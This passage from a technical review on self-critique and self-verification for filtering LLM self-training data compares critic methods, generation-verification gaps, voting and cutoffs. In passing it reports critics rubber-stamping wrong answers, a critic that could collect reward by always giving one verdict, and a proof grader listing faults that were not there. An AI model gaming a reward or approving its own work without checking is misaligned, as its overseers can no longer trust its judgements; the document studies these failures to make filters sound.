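A model that fails to find an error by itself can often find it when it has a correct solution to compare with. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, used this to let Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write its own training critiques. Without a reference solution, the model tended to approve wrong solutions, which Tang and colleagues call "rubber-stamping". They therefore had it analyse a correct solution before criticising and correcting another solution to the same problem. The model then checked its correction without the reference, and they kept only critiques whose corrections passed. They left the reference solution out during training so that the model would learn to criticise without it.

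The rate at which the model reached a correct answer after criticising a solution rose from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on its own solutions. The second result is the relevant one for self-training. There may have been little room to improve, since OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached only 65.8% on the same solutions. The self-check also passed 91.8% of critiques on GSM8K but only 27.1% on olympiad problems, so the critic got the least practice on hard problems, where errors are most common.

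Critics trained on critiques written without the reference solutions levelled off at an average of 55.1% across the three tests, compared with 58.3% for those trained on critiques written with them. Another way to get training material with known faults is to plant errors in correct solutions. Critics trained this way ended at 49.0%, below the untrained model's 53.0%. The planted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables.

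Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, also start from a critic that can see the reference solution, but they do not fine-tune on its critiques. Instead, the same model writes a critique without the reference, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the informed critic. They also reward correct verdicts. In their test, Qwen3-8B revised its solutions to hard maths problems for up to 20 rounds with feedback from different critics. On problems that it solved less than a fifth of the time, its final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained critic and 27.4% with the trained one. The most important result for filtering is that the trained critic's precision was three to five times higher when both critics accepted the same share of solutions.

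Fine-tuning on the informed critic's text, which is closer to what SELF did with text from GPT-4, brought no gain in these tests. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the student practising only on the teacher's sentences, so that it does poorly when it has to continue its own. They do not claim that this holds generally, and Tang and colleagues did get gains from fine-tuning, with a model nine times as large and different tests.

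### Rewarding the verdict

A critic can learn from final answers alone with reinforcement learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models this way in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*.

1. The current model makes eight attempts at each of a batch of maths problems.
2. A rule-based program marks the attempts against an answer key.
3. The researchers drop unusable attempts, and every question on which all attempts were wrong. From the rest they pick equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, spread over many questions.
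4. The model sees a question with one of these answers and judges it. It gets a reward if its verdict agrees with the key.

The balancing in step 3 stops the model from collecting rewards by always giving the same verdict. If 80% of the answers were correct, approving everything would be right 80% of the time, but in a balanced batch it is right only half the time. Because every batch contains fresh attempts, the critic also keeps practising on the kinds of mistakes the current model makes.

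Dropping the questions on which every attempt failed is more of a problem for a self-training loop. Chen and colleagues regard these questions as too hard to be useful for training, but without them the critic never practises on questions the model always gets wrong, which is where systematic errors occur.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and only on maths. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step for a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, where several of Chen's co-authors work. When the model's answers stop improving, it is trained for a while to judge its own attempts instead. According to the report, this speeds up training, and even strong reasoning models often judge their own work poorly. *LaSeR* (2025) trains models to answer and score themselves at the same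 time, using their probabilities at the last token as the score. When judging their own solutions, the models reached about 80% on F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections, and matched a separate reward model with 72 billion parameters.

Mathematical proofs have no final answer to check against, so the first judgements have to come from people. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. (This group is at the company DeepSeek and is not the one whose answer key Zhu and Kang re-examined.) They rewarded the critic for coming close to the expert's grade, but it could give a bad proof the right grade while listing faults that weren't there. They therefore added a second critic, trained on experts' ratings of critiques, to check whether the reported faults exist. The second critic's average rating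 of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate.

When the model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then made accurate self-assessment part of the reward, with a weight of 0.24 against 0.76 for the proof itself. They also phased out the experts, and in the last two rounds they took labels from many critiques of each proof and further checks of any reported faults. These labels agreed well with expert judgement. This is the clearest case here of a critic producing its own training data, although the process began with paid mathematicians.

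### Judging with little or no critic training

In Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), a model scores several of its own answers and trains on pairs of the best and the worst. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two later methods that also train the model as a judge. In Meta-Rewarding, the model compares its own judgements and learns from the better ones. Self-Taught Evaluators generates a good answer and a deliberately worse one for each instruction, so the correct verdict is known in advance, and trains the judge only on reasoning that reaches that verdict.

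Such methods can work without a stronger teacher. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) used four rounds of training to build an 11-billion-parameter model that judges answers about images. On one benchmark, it performed comparably to Claude 3.5 and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model. *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training* (ICLR 2026) is closer to SELF's purpose. It trains a model to answer and to critique itself at the same time, and uses the critiques to select the model's own data for the next round. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models improved at following instructions and at telling good answers from bad.

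The easiest option is to ask an existing chat model to judge answers, without training it as a critic. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, did this with number puzzles and integrals and used the verdicts as rewards. Qwen2.5 7B improved by 8% over its baseline and outperformed GPT-4o at integration. Both tasks suit the method unusually well because their answers are easy to check. One can check an integral, for example, by differentiating it. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well on open-ended medical and scientific questions when it judged itself as when much larger models judged it.

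A model may have part of this skill before anyone trains it. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) notes that base models can already estimate to some extent whether their answers are correct, and its method draws out a model's ability to predict a judge's scores with very little data. But an untrained judge can be badly wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), replacing the self-judge with a dedicated judge of 13 billion parameters clearly improved the trained model, though one of 6 billion did not.

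### Does learning to judge improve answering, and the reverse?

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of each model, one only to answer and one only to judge. The table shows the answering version's average accuracy on six maths tests and the share of another model's solutions that the judging version assessed correctly.

| Qwen2.5 model | Answering, trained to answer | Answering, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
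|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The models trained only to judge answered about as well as those trained to answer, and their solutions were shorter. This is weaker evidence for the smallest model, because training it to answer helped little. Its most common answer across 32 attempts was right on 52.2% of MATH-500 problems before training, 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to judge. Alternating between the two tasks gave the best averages for two of the three sizes and nearly the best for the third. SELF had given weaker evidence of the same effect, with a gain of 0.9 points in Vicuna's accuracy when critiques were added to the revised answers.

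Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer does little to improve judging. Results from their smaller models support this, but the 7B model improved at judging almost as much from practice in answering as from practice in judging. It is unknown whether the remaining difference would disappear in larger models.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) seems to give a more favourable answer. In it, variants of a 4-billion-parameter model judged their own work after different kinds of reinforcement learning. Variants that answered better also judged better when they saw only the final answer (a correlation of 0.63). But if the judging score is the share of correct verdicts, some of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that approves every answer also scores higher when more answers are right. On one maths competition, training raised the answering score from 56.0% to 77.7% and the judging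 score from 72.9% to 81.2%, so on that measure the model's lead over approving every answer fell from 17 points to less than 4.

When the same variants saw the full reasoning, those that answered better tended to judge worse (a correlation of −0.53). Training on several subjects at once lowered the average judging score from 83.3 to 58.1, although training on tool use raised it to 91.1. The correlations are unreliable because there were so few variants, but the drop to 58.1 is large. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) found one way such a drop can happen. Very small models rewarded only for correct answers learned to approve too many of their own steps, and so in effect stopped checking them.

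A self-training loop risks the same drop because each round trains the model mainly on answers. Lu and colleagues guard against this by adding GPT-4's original critiques to the training data in every round.

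## Measuring whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

Before the critic filters any data, its developer can test it on questions with known answers. The model answers the questions, the critic judges the answers without seeing the answer key, and the developer compares the critic's judgments with the key. The questions should resemble those in the self-training loop, since a critic that judges school arithmetic well may misjudge answers to olympiad problems.

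Deciding what to calculate from the results is harder, because precision, accept rates and the share of errors caught can all look good even when the critic cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's answers improve when a critic's judgements decide how much each answer counts. Write J(f) for the average score of the answers from a model f. A critic g gives each answer a weight. Multiply the model's probability for each answer by its weight, then rescale so that the probabilities for each question again add up to 1, and call the result f[w]. The generation-verification gap is

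gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In self-training, f and g are the same model.

If each answer is either right or wrong, J(f) is the raw accuracy. If the filter either keeps or drops each answer, the weights are 1 and 0, and J(f[w]) is the precision, meaning the accuracy of the kept answers. The gap is then precision minus raw accuracy, calculated for each question and then averaged.

Suppose the model attempts the alarm problem 16 times and gives the right answer, 22, in 12 attempts and a wrong answer, 24, in the other four. Its raw accuracy is 75%. If the critic keeps nine of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, its precision is 90%, and the gap between precision and raw accuracy on this question is 15 points.

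In general, for a question with raw accuracy *a*, true-accept rate *t* and false-accept rate *s*, a little algebra gives

gap = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *s*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*s*)

The gap is zero when the critic accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero when *a* is 0 or 1, because the answers are then all wrong or all right. The gap is negative when the critic prefers wrong answers, though Song and colleagues note that a developer could still use a small set of labelled answers to adjust the weights until they help.

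A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides each question's gap by the room for improvement, 1 − *a*, before averaging. In the alarm example, the relative gap is 15/25, or 60%. On a question with 10% accuracy, the same 15-point gap would give 15/90, or about 17%.

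### Why the answers must be to the same question

Imagine a filter that looks only at the question. Half the questions are easy, and the model gets them right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 10% of the time. The filter keeps 80% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, whether or not they are correct. With 100 answers of each kind:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
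|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before filtering | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Easy, kept | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Hard, before filtering | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Hard, kept | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| All, before filtering | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All, kept | 74 | 26 | 74% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 74%, although the filter cannot separate right answers from wrong ones on any single question. On each question, precision equals raw accuracy, so the generation-verification gap is zero.

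On pooled figures, this useless critic looks better than SELF's. It accepts 74% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones, a difference of 48 percentage points, compared with about 31 for the SELF filter. It catches 74% of wrong answers, compared with 64% for the SELF filter. Lu and colleagues' figures also pool answers to different questions, so they can't show whether SELF's critic was only recognising hard questions. Some of the rise from 30% to 44% in their first round may have come from dropping those questions.

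The distinction matters a good deal for training. In the example, 80 of the 100 kept answers are to questions the model already gets right nine times in ten. Of the few kept answers to hard questions, nine in ten are still wrong, so filtering has not improved the training data for those questions.

A test for this needs several answers to each question, and some questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the model never solves a question, a critic that rejects every attempt is filtering perfectly, but this adds nothing to the gap between how it treats right and wrong answers to the same question, because there are no right answers to compare. The developer should check those questions separately, by comparing how often the critic rejects answers to them with how often it rejects right answers to questions that look equally hard.

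### Which models had a gap in 2024

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to every question and had the model judge each answer once. Several judgements per answer would have been better, but they lacked the computing power. They used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families so that chat training would not confound the comparison. They tried three kinds of judging. In multiple-choice judging, an answer's score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct". In reasoned judging, the model writes a justification and then gives either a mark from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

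On school and competition maths, the smallest models, including two Qwen models with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 7B, had no gap or a negative one with nearly every kind of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. There were exceptions, such as the positive gap of 3.4 points that one of the paper's tables shows for the smaller Qwen-2 model with multiple choice. Multiple choice also failed in some cases for models with up to 32 billion parameters, while reasoned judging gave every medium and large model a positive gap.

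With reasoned marks, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that compute, at a different rate for each model family. The plain gap showed no such trend. Larger models could remove a larger share of their errors but had fewer to remove. For Qwen-2 72B, the plain gap was between 2 and 3 points with multiple choice and with both kinds of reasoned judging.

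The maths results did not carry over to other tasks. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Model | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

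Song and colleagues had expected this for facts, because a model needs the same knowledge to check a trivia answer as to produce it. The sudoku result is more surprising, since checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, yet only models with about 70 billion parameters benefited from checking. For Qwen-2 72B, filtering nearly tripled the accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that the pre-training data contained plenty of checked maths but few checked sudokus, and that the smaller models could not reason well enough to check the grids unaided. They call this analysis post-hoc. If it is right, a developer can't assume that a critic will work just because the task is easy to check in principle.

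These results come from older models that weren't trained as critics, so the model size at which a gap appears is not a fixed limit. Chen and colleagues found that training can make even a small model a better judge. The gap can also shrink during self-training, and in Song and colleagues' runs it fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds.

### Recognising a fact without being able to produce it

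In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) seem at first to contradict the finding on facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to state each fact and to judge whether a given candidate was correct. In all the model families, models learned to recognise facts before they could produce them, and for a while they recognised facts well above chance but hardly ever produced them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

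Both findings can be true because the critics judged different things. Song and colleagues' critic judged the model's own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, half of them correct. Even if a model always recognises the right answer, when it never writes that answer itself, *a* = 0 and its gap in self-training is zero. Its ability to recognise right answers could help a filter only once some of its own samples contain them.

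Davidson and colleagues define the gap for self-improvement differently, as the critic's share of correct verdicts minus the model's accuracy. In SELF's first round, 30 of every 100 answers were right. The filter kept 20 of those and dropped 45 of the wrong ones, so 65 of its verdicts were correct. This measure therefore gives 65 − 30 = 35 points, compared with 14 for precision minus raw accuracy. A critic that rejected every answer would score higher, at 70 − 30 = 40 points, but leave no data. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by giving right and wrong candidates equal weight, but anyone comparing "gaps" between papers should check which measure each paper uses.

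They also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions and trained the models on those. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer, but as critics they accepted both the old answer and the new one. Training on a correction therefore does not necessarily teach a critic to reject the old answer, and a filter that relied on such a critic could keep the old answer if it still appeared among the samples.

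They tested whether larger models behave the same way by asking GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise the answer for the least documented events. They could recognise but not produce it for better documented events, and could do both for the best documented. A critic of factual answers is therefore probably most useful for facts the model can recognise but not produce.

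### How good does a selector have to be?

A filter doesn't need to be very accurate to improve the data, since any filter with a higher true-accept rate than false-accept rate does so. Whether a model trained on the result will also be better is a separate matter. Feng and colleagues worked out the answer for a simplified case, with two possible labels, a linear classifier and unlimited data. Let *p* be the share of labels that the generator gets wrong, φ the true-accept rate and ψ the false-accept rate. The filter keeps right labels in proportion to (1 − *p*)φ and wrong ones in proportion to *p*ψ. The two are equal when *p* reaches the breakdown point

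*p*\* = φ / (φ + ψ) = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If the generator's error rate is below the breakdown point, most of the labels that pass the filter are right and the trained classifier becomes perfect, while above it the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. The breakdown point is 50% without a filter and 100% with an oracle filter. With a filter that accepts 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, it is 80%.

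In SELF, the filter had a breakdown point of about 65% and 70% of the answers were wrong. By this rule training should have failed, but accuracy rose. The rule assumes only two labels, so all errors push training in the same direction, whereas wrong answers to word problems push it in different directions. SELF's training data also included material from GPT-4.

In a more realistic test, Feng and colleagues returned to the network that computes eigenvalues. They built filters that kept every good solution and a chosen share of the bad ones. Without filtering, a new model trained on 10 million of the network's solutions was worse than the network itself, despite having 50 times the original amount of data. An oracle filter nearly doubled the accuracy. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the old one at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the filter keeps just over half of the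 bad solutions.

Their most surprising result comes from news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on an eighth of a large collection of articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise every article in the collection. Llama-2 itself and a fine-tuned Llama-3 each selected summaries to train the next model, keeping those with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Training on Llama-2's selection produced a model that beat the original, but Llama-3's selection was about as good as picking at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2.

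This appears to conflict with another result from Song and colleagues, who found that a critic with more pre-training computation gave a larger gap when the model writing the answers stayed the same. But their critics judged the answers explicitly, and each choice was between answers to the same question. Perplexity involves no judgement of quality, and Llama-3 may have assigned some of Llama-2's answers high perplexity only because the phrasing was unlike its training data. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to Llama-3's weaker correlation with the generator.

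Llama-2's success also looks much like the easy-question example. Llama-2 wrote only one summary per article, so a selector could choose between articles but not between summaries of the same article. According to Feng and colleagues, self-selection favours samples that are easy to learn, and the gain came from a changed mix of articles, many of them new to the generator. The eigenvalue network gained nothing when it had to choose between its own solutions to the same problem.

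So a model can learn something useful from answers that were selected without judging them individually. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring *p*\* on labelled examples before training, and in their experiments it tracked the trained models' performance well. But *p*\* pools all the questions, and the filter in the easy-question example would score 74% on it. *p*\* is a reasonable guide to choosing a selector for a particular generator, and a better one than assuming that the stronger model will select better. The developer still has to compare answers to the same question to find out whether the critic can judge answers.

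### When there is no answer key

All these measurements need known answers, which much open-ended work lacks. The nearest substitute is to compare the critic with experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers.

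The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimated the 77% from the scores of researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussions. Before the discussions, and with no selection for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals for the same prompt, barely above chance. So most such proposals have no clear expert verdict for a critic to match.

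Fable 5's 60% is also close to what luck would produce. With 92 pairs, guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would average almost 60%. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. All the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

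Most of the 92 pairs combine proposals written for different prompts. The models did worse on the 18 pairs that share a prompt, which are closer to the choice a self-training filter has to make. They gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt closely, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on these few pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

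A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. The time estimate fits the paper's schedule, which gave researchers 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. With more time, experts might agree more often, and models might do better too.

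Models do far better at research when they can see experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models plan experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison with *TASTE* is loose, because planning experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. But a model in *TasteVal* could drop an idea after it scored poorly, whereas a critic reading a proposal has only its own judgement to go on.

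## Setting the filter

A developer who has measured a critic still has to turn it into a filter. That means deciding what to ask the critic, how often to ask, where to put the cut-off, and how many answers to generate. One rule links these choices to the precision of the training data:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (true-accept rate / false-accept rate)

The odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. The filter multiplies the number of right answers by its accept rate for right answers, and the number of wrong answers by its accept rate for wrong ones.

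Halving a filter's false-accept rate doubles the odds that an answer it keeps is right, and so does doubling its true-accept rate. But a filter that already keeps two thirds of the right answers can raise those odds by at most 50% by keeping more of them. Most of the room for improvement is in lowering the false-accept rate, which can keep falling towards zero.

For SELF's first-round filter, the ratio of the two rates was about 1.9, enough to raise the accuracy of the training data from 30% to 44%. The filter also reduced the number of correct examples from about 1,196 to 794, going by rounded counts. When Lu and colleagues ran the round without the filter, test accuracy was 26.90%, compared with 27.67% with it. That difference could be due to chance. They attribute the modest gain to the smaller training set.

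*VisionFoundry* (2026) reports a hand check of 140 candidates from a pipeline that makes synthetic training images. Its filter kept 99 of 109 good candidates and one of 31 bad ones, so it kept good candidates at about 28 times the rate of bad ones. At SELF's starting accuracy, that ratio would have given a precision of 92%. The ratio is a fragile estimate, because keeping one more bad candidate would have halved it.

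### What to ask the critic

SELF's critic goes through an answer step by step and then gives one verdict. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) splits the judgement into three checks. The model runs them on its own answers without an answer key, tools or a stronger model.

1. **Cycle consistency.** The model sees only the answer and guesses what question it was meant to answer. It then compares its guess with the real question. A solution to a different alarm problem, say one where the alarm first rings three times, should fail here.
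2. **Factual errors.** The model looks for wrong facts, numbers or formulas and for faulty logic. The prompt tells it to lean towards accepting a statement when unsure.
3. **Total correctness.** The model works out its own solution, compares the answer with it, and accepts only an answer that is complete and at least 95% correct.

The model repeats each check several times, and one unfavourable verdict is enough to reject the answer.

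Lee and Liang compared this cascade with a simple prompt that asks only whether the answer is accurate and correct. In both cases, Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each of about 53,000 maths questions and judged them with five votes per check. Training on the accepted answers raised its average score on two competitions, AIME 2026 and the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), by 4.9 points with the simple prompt and 8.4 with the cascade.

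The comparison does not show the effect of the checks' wording alone, because an answer needed 15 favourable verdicts to pass the cascade and only five to pass the simple prompt. Part of the advantage may also come from having the model solve the problem before judging. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. Lee and Liang do not report either filter's precision or accept rate.

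Such figures exist for the method they adapted. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed it in *UQ* to screen answers to unsolved questions, and tested it on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known solutions. Their figures imply that only 65 of the answers, or 13%, were right. When they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was correct, it accepted 91% of the right ones, but only 13.3% of the answers it accepted were right, barely more than with no filter. OpenAI's o3 reached 20.7% with the same prompt. The highest share of right answers, 40%, came from running the cascade with both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and requiring both to approve, but this kept only a quarter of the right answers.

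### How often to ask

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that its critic accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. With one verdict per answer, filtering raises the odds that an answer is right from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.95/0.40 = 3.6, a precision of 78%.

If the filter requires five favourable verdicts and the critic's errors are independent, a right answer passes with probability 0.95⁵ = 77% and a wrong one with probability 0.40⁵ = 1%. The odds that a passing answer is right rise to 113 to 1, and precision rises to 99%. If the critic makes the same errors every time, precision stays at 78%.

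A mixture of the two is more realistic. In the last column below, the critic accepts a fifth of the wrong answers every time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so it again accepts 40% of wrong answers overall. It rejects right answers at random, 5% of the time.

| Favourable verdicts required | Independent errors | Same errors every time | Some wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
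| 1 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 78% | 85% |
| 10 | >99% | 78% | 82% |
| 20 | >99% | 78% | 73% |

In the mixed case, precision peaks at three verdicts and then falls, because by the third verdict the filter has removed nearly all the wrong answers it can, and each additional verdict mostly removes right ones.

Real critics seem closer to repeating the same errors than to making independent ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models several times which of two responses was better and took the majority choice. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Under the formula the paper uses for correlated votes, five unanimous verdicts in the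 example above would have a precision of 79% at a correlation of 0.95 and 84% at 0.7. These figures are rough because the correlations come from a different kind of judging.

Adding other models as judges helps less than one might expect. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine different judge models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

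Requiring unanimity can also discard many right answers for little gain in precision. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, one correctness check by o3 kept 50% of right answers with a precision of 22.0%. Requiring answers to pass all five of five checks raised precision to 26.5% but kept only 14% of right answers. Requiring a majority of the five gave almost the same precision, 25.9%, and kept 57%. Lengthening o3's cascade from three repetitions to five lowered both precision and the share of right answers kept (last column of the table).

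### Where to cut

If a critic scores answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, the filter needs a cutoff. For open-ended requests, SELF's critic rates answers from 1 to 10, and the filter keeps those that score 7 or higher. Lu and colleagues describe this cutoff as a balance between quality and quantity. The best balance depends on how much keeping a wrong example harms training compared with losing a right one.

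*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for fine-tuning on code. It used hidden unit tests instead of a critic, so the errors could be controlled exactly. Each training set had 1,300 programs that Qwen3-4B had written, and only the share of correct ones varied. The model's gain was almost exactly proportional to that share: 7.4 points when all the programs were correct, 5.4 at 75%, 3.6 at 50% and 1.9 at 25%.

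They then kept the number of programs per problem fixed and compared the two kinds of filter error. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs made no measurable difference (−0.03 points), because enough correct ones remained to reach that number. Replacing a quarter of the programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points. The cut-off for fine-tuning can therefore be very strict as long as enough correct answers remain.

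The same advice is riskier for RLVR, which pushes the model away from rejected answers. When Zhou and colleagues marked a quarter of correct attempts as failures, 61% of the model's attempts during training were actually correct, compared with 70% under an accurate checker. On held-out problems, false rejections also appeared to do more harm than false accepts, but the difference could have been due to chance.

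It is also unclear whether the proportional rule extends to maths. Zhou and colleagues' model learned almost nothing from wrong programs, but models in the earlier maths experiments could learn a good deal from failed solutions.

### How many answers to generate

Generating more answers doesn't change the filter's two rates, but it can change which questions end up in the data. Suppose a model gets 100 easy questions right 90% of the time and 100 hard ones right 10% of the time, and we keep the first accepted answer to each. The loose filter below uses the single verdict from the voting example, and the strict one requires five unanimous verdicts with independent errors.

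| Filter | Answers per question | Easy questions kept | Hard questions kept | Hard ones with a right answer | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 | 90 | 46 | 10 | 70% |
| Loose | 8 | 100 | 99 | 21 | 58% |
| Strict | 1 | 70 | 9 | 8 | 99% |
| Strict | 8 | 100 | 52 | 46 | 96% |

Making more attempts at each question gets nearly every hard question past the loose filter and into the data, usually with a wrong answer. It also gets many more hard questions past the strict filter, and most of those answers are right.

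Zhou and colleagues found the same interaction on code. With the size of the training set fixed, going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem added 1.62 points when programs had to pass all their tests. When the filter instead let in programs that passed at least half their tests but not all, the extra attempts had no measurable effect.

Lee and Liang varied both the number of answers and the number of votes, using the model's own cascade on Qwen3-4B. The table gives the mean gain in points over the starting model, on two held-out tests per subject. (Their abstract adds the two gains together, so its figures are twice as large.)

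| Answers per question | Votes per check | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | – | 2.4 | 3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The case for filtering is clearest in code. Training on unfiltered programs made the model worse on both tests, while filtering with eight answers and five votes improved it on both. However, the loss is not inevitable, as Lee and Liang cite a method called Simple Self-Distillation that improved code generation using unchecked outputs.

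In maths, even unfiltered answers helped, but the 8.4-point gain was much larger than the gain from any other setting. The same setting gained an average of 5.0 points on the four maths tests that Lee and Liang used to choose checkpoints, compared with 3.8 without a filter. The filter's real advantage on the maths competitions is probably well below the 6 points in the table, because the competitions are short and all the runs used the same training seed.

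With eight answers and five votes, the model with 8 billion parameters gained 4.6 points in maths, 2.7 in science and 5.0 in code. The one with 0.6 billion gained 3.2, 4.4 and 2.1. Lee and Liang suggest that the smallest model may struggle to write or check good solutions, and that the largest may already solve many of the questions. The 0.6-billion model's science gain comes entirely from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, where its score rose from 16.7% to 26.4%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model may mainly have learned to give its answer in the expected form.

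The method also takes a lot of compute. Generating eight answers and judging each one 20 times takes 168 calls per question, or almost 9 million for the maths set. Lee and Liang also tried skipping the training and using up to 168 calls on each test question. Qwen3-4B then gained an average of 7.4 points on the two competitions, only a point less than with training, but this approach needs the extra calls for every new question.

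In Lee and Liang's maths test, the model generated eight answers to each question. Training on every accepted answer gave a mean gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for keeping only the first accepted answer to each question. Keeping them all gives more weight to questions that the model already answers well, which is the easy-question effect again.

### Re-solving instead of judging

A filter can also work without an explicit verdict. On-Policy Self-Training (OPST), in which the model writes its own questions and uses its own answers as hints, has two such filters, which Sick and colleagues call pseudo-verification and the consensus gate.

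For pseudo-verification, the model solves its question again in a fresh context, then rewords the question and solves that version too. The filter keeps the example only if both answers match the original. If the answer changes with the wording, the question is often ambiguous.

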